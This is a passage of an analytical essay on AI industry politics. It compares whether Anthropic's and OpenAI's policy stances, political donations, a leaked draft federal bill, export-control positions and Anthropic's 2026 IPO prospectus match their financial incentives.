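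The two companies' leaders differ more sharply in their political giving. Brockman, acting personally, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was less than a tenth of one percent of what Anthropic raised from investors the same month, so it was hardly a financial sacrifice. But a company that wanted only to avoid controversy and keep its regulatory costs low would have given to the other side or to nobody.

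Anthropic came closest to the profit-seeker's position in a draft federal bill that it shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in the autumn of 2026. The bill would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Calvin thought this set an enormously high bar for blocking anything. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that some members would not vote for a bill that left the states free to set their own rules. He added that the company would revise the wording. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that the draft was far from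 a strong standard and a bad sign of what Anthropic would settle for.

Weeks later, in a November essay, Amodei instead called for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for developers to remain liable under ordinary civil law even when they followed the new rules, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Both proposals run against an AI company's interest in keeping its costs down. The timing suggests that criticism had some effect, although Amodei may have wanted more than his lobbyists thought Congress would pass.

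By then the request had become riskier for Anthropic. The Business Times noted that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public worry had made safety legislation more likely. In 2025 a company could call for strict rules knowing that none would come, but in November 2026 it might get them. A cynic would answer that a clever company tries to write a law that is coming anyway, and the leaked draft supports that view somewhat.

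### What investors heard

Headline figures for Anthropic's share sale differ because they count different things. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its seven founders sold about 23 million more, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These sales raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), with about $2 billion going to the founders. A private sale to technology companies added $26 billion, for a total of more than $107 billion. SpaceX's offering in June had raised $75 billion at first, and $85.7 billion once its banks exercised an option on extra shares.

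Anthropic needed the money to meet its spending commitments, not to survive. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), so at the present rate that one supplier will take more than half of it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted that slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash, because its customers pay for what they use while many of its costs are fixed. On those terms, Anthropic can afford to delay one model by six weeks, but it might not be able to afford slowing for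 a year while competitors carried on.

Unsurprisingly, then, Anthropic made few promises to investors about pacing. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of the slowdown has to be industry-wide. Its business plan centers on having AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In September, Amodei had given AI building better AI as his first reason for slowing down.

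These two positions are compatible if, as Amodei argued, every company faces the same pressure and only a common rule can relieve it. But a company cannot want both outcomes equally, and the prospectus commits Anthropic to one of them whatever Congress does. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own development until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). An investor could reasonably read this as legal caution, but it is a serious admission to anyone relying on Anthropic to know when to slow down. Yet Amodei also asked Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day wait on the work that Anthropic had told investors it could not do without, which no profit-seeking company would do unless it was sure the rule would hurt its competitors more.

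The prospectus describes China differently than Anthropic's papers for Washington do. In their opening letter, the founders listed authoritarian abuse as one of four kinds of risk, along with misuse, loss of control and economic disruption. They addressed it in one sentence, committing to work with "free societies". In the risk factors, which Zhou went through, China is mostly a business problem. Stricter Western rules could let less regulated competitors move faster, the government could bar sales to more customers, and a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies for years. Export rules had already cost Anthropic sales in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted its two strongest models worldwide and the company suspended all access to them.

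The first of those risks repeats the democratic-lead argument but leaves out democracy. The warning to senators is that a Chinese lead threatens freedom, while the warning to shareholders is that stricter rules at home threaten market share. Securities law explains some of the difference, but the two versions also show how easily the same facts about China can be used for both purposes.

Bloomberg mentioned an older charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing" by describing its products as so good that they are dangerous. If alarm sold shares, the prospectus should have been Anthropic's most alarming publication, but thezvi found that it mentioned extinction briefly and treated the difficulty of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary engineering matter. The charge may still be right about customers, who could be impressed by a model too dangerous for general release.

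Investors seem to have cared little about safety in either direction. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that buyers' estimates of the company's value fell in October and November from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, first after a briefing on Anthropic's finances and then after a drop in technology shares. The prospectus contained more than 90 pages of risk factors, and the shares still sold for more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. They rose by more than 10 percent on 30 November, when Amodei wrote about the delay to the next model. The rise followed a bad week and may have had other causes, but there is little sign that investors thought the delay would hurt the company.

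Shareholders could not have forced Anthropic to go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticized this arrangement for giving public shareholders no voice in how the company is run. That is a drawback for investors but useful to anyone worried about pressure for profit, and it means the founders cannot blame shareholders if Anthropic abandons its principles. The founders themselves have about $150 billion at stake at the offer price, though Amodei wrote in January that all seven had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

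Anthropic's success has also lost it support. Nine days after the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

### Different interests, similar arguments

OpenAI's new corporate form is the clearest case of a public reason that fit a financial incentive. SoftBank, the main investor in the March 2025 funding round, could have cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI defended the change mainly as it had defended the capped-profit company in 2019, by saying that its mission needed more capital than a charity could raise. This was true, though a company seeking only profit would have said the same. OpenAI used the China argument mainly in Washington, which could grant power lines and favourable copyright rules. But the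 restructuring depended on the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who cared about whether the non-profit was getting a fair deal.

In 2024 and 2025 both companies said that democracies must lead, and each drew the policy that suited its own customers. In September 2026 they again made the same argument, this time for slowing down, although their interests differed. According to thezvi, Anthropic had a poor third quarter compared with OpenAI. Its revenue still grew by about 45 percent in three months, but customers disliked several of its models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed them. A company that is losing ground has an obvious reason to ask everyone to slow down, and Amodei did so that quarter. Altman agreed at once, even though OpenAI had momentum and soon afterwards told investors that its growth had sped up since Astra's launch.

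Later events favour Amodei. Ten days after his essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi judged clearly the best model available, and the commercial reason for a slowdown disappeared. Yet in November Amodei asked for more restraint than before. OpenAI has given up less through Altman's agreement than it might seem, since its pauses followed its own accidents. In November, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on superintelligence without saying what the limit should be.

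The pattern is reversed on export controls, where the companies had similar interests but made different arguments. Both need Nvidia's chips and have welcomed its money. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and two months later it promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls, while Anthropic went on campaigning for them. OpenAI's data-centre projects with foreign governments gave it an extra reason to stay silent. Anthropic also had a reason to stay silent, because many people in Congress already wanted stricter controls. A company that cared only about profit could have let them make the case and benefited from the result without annoying its most important supplier.
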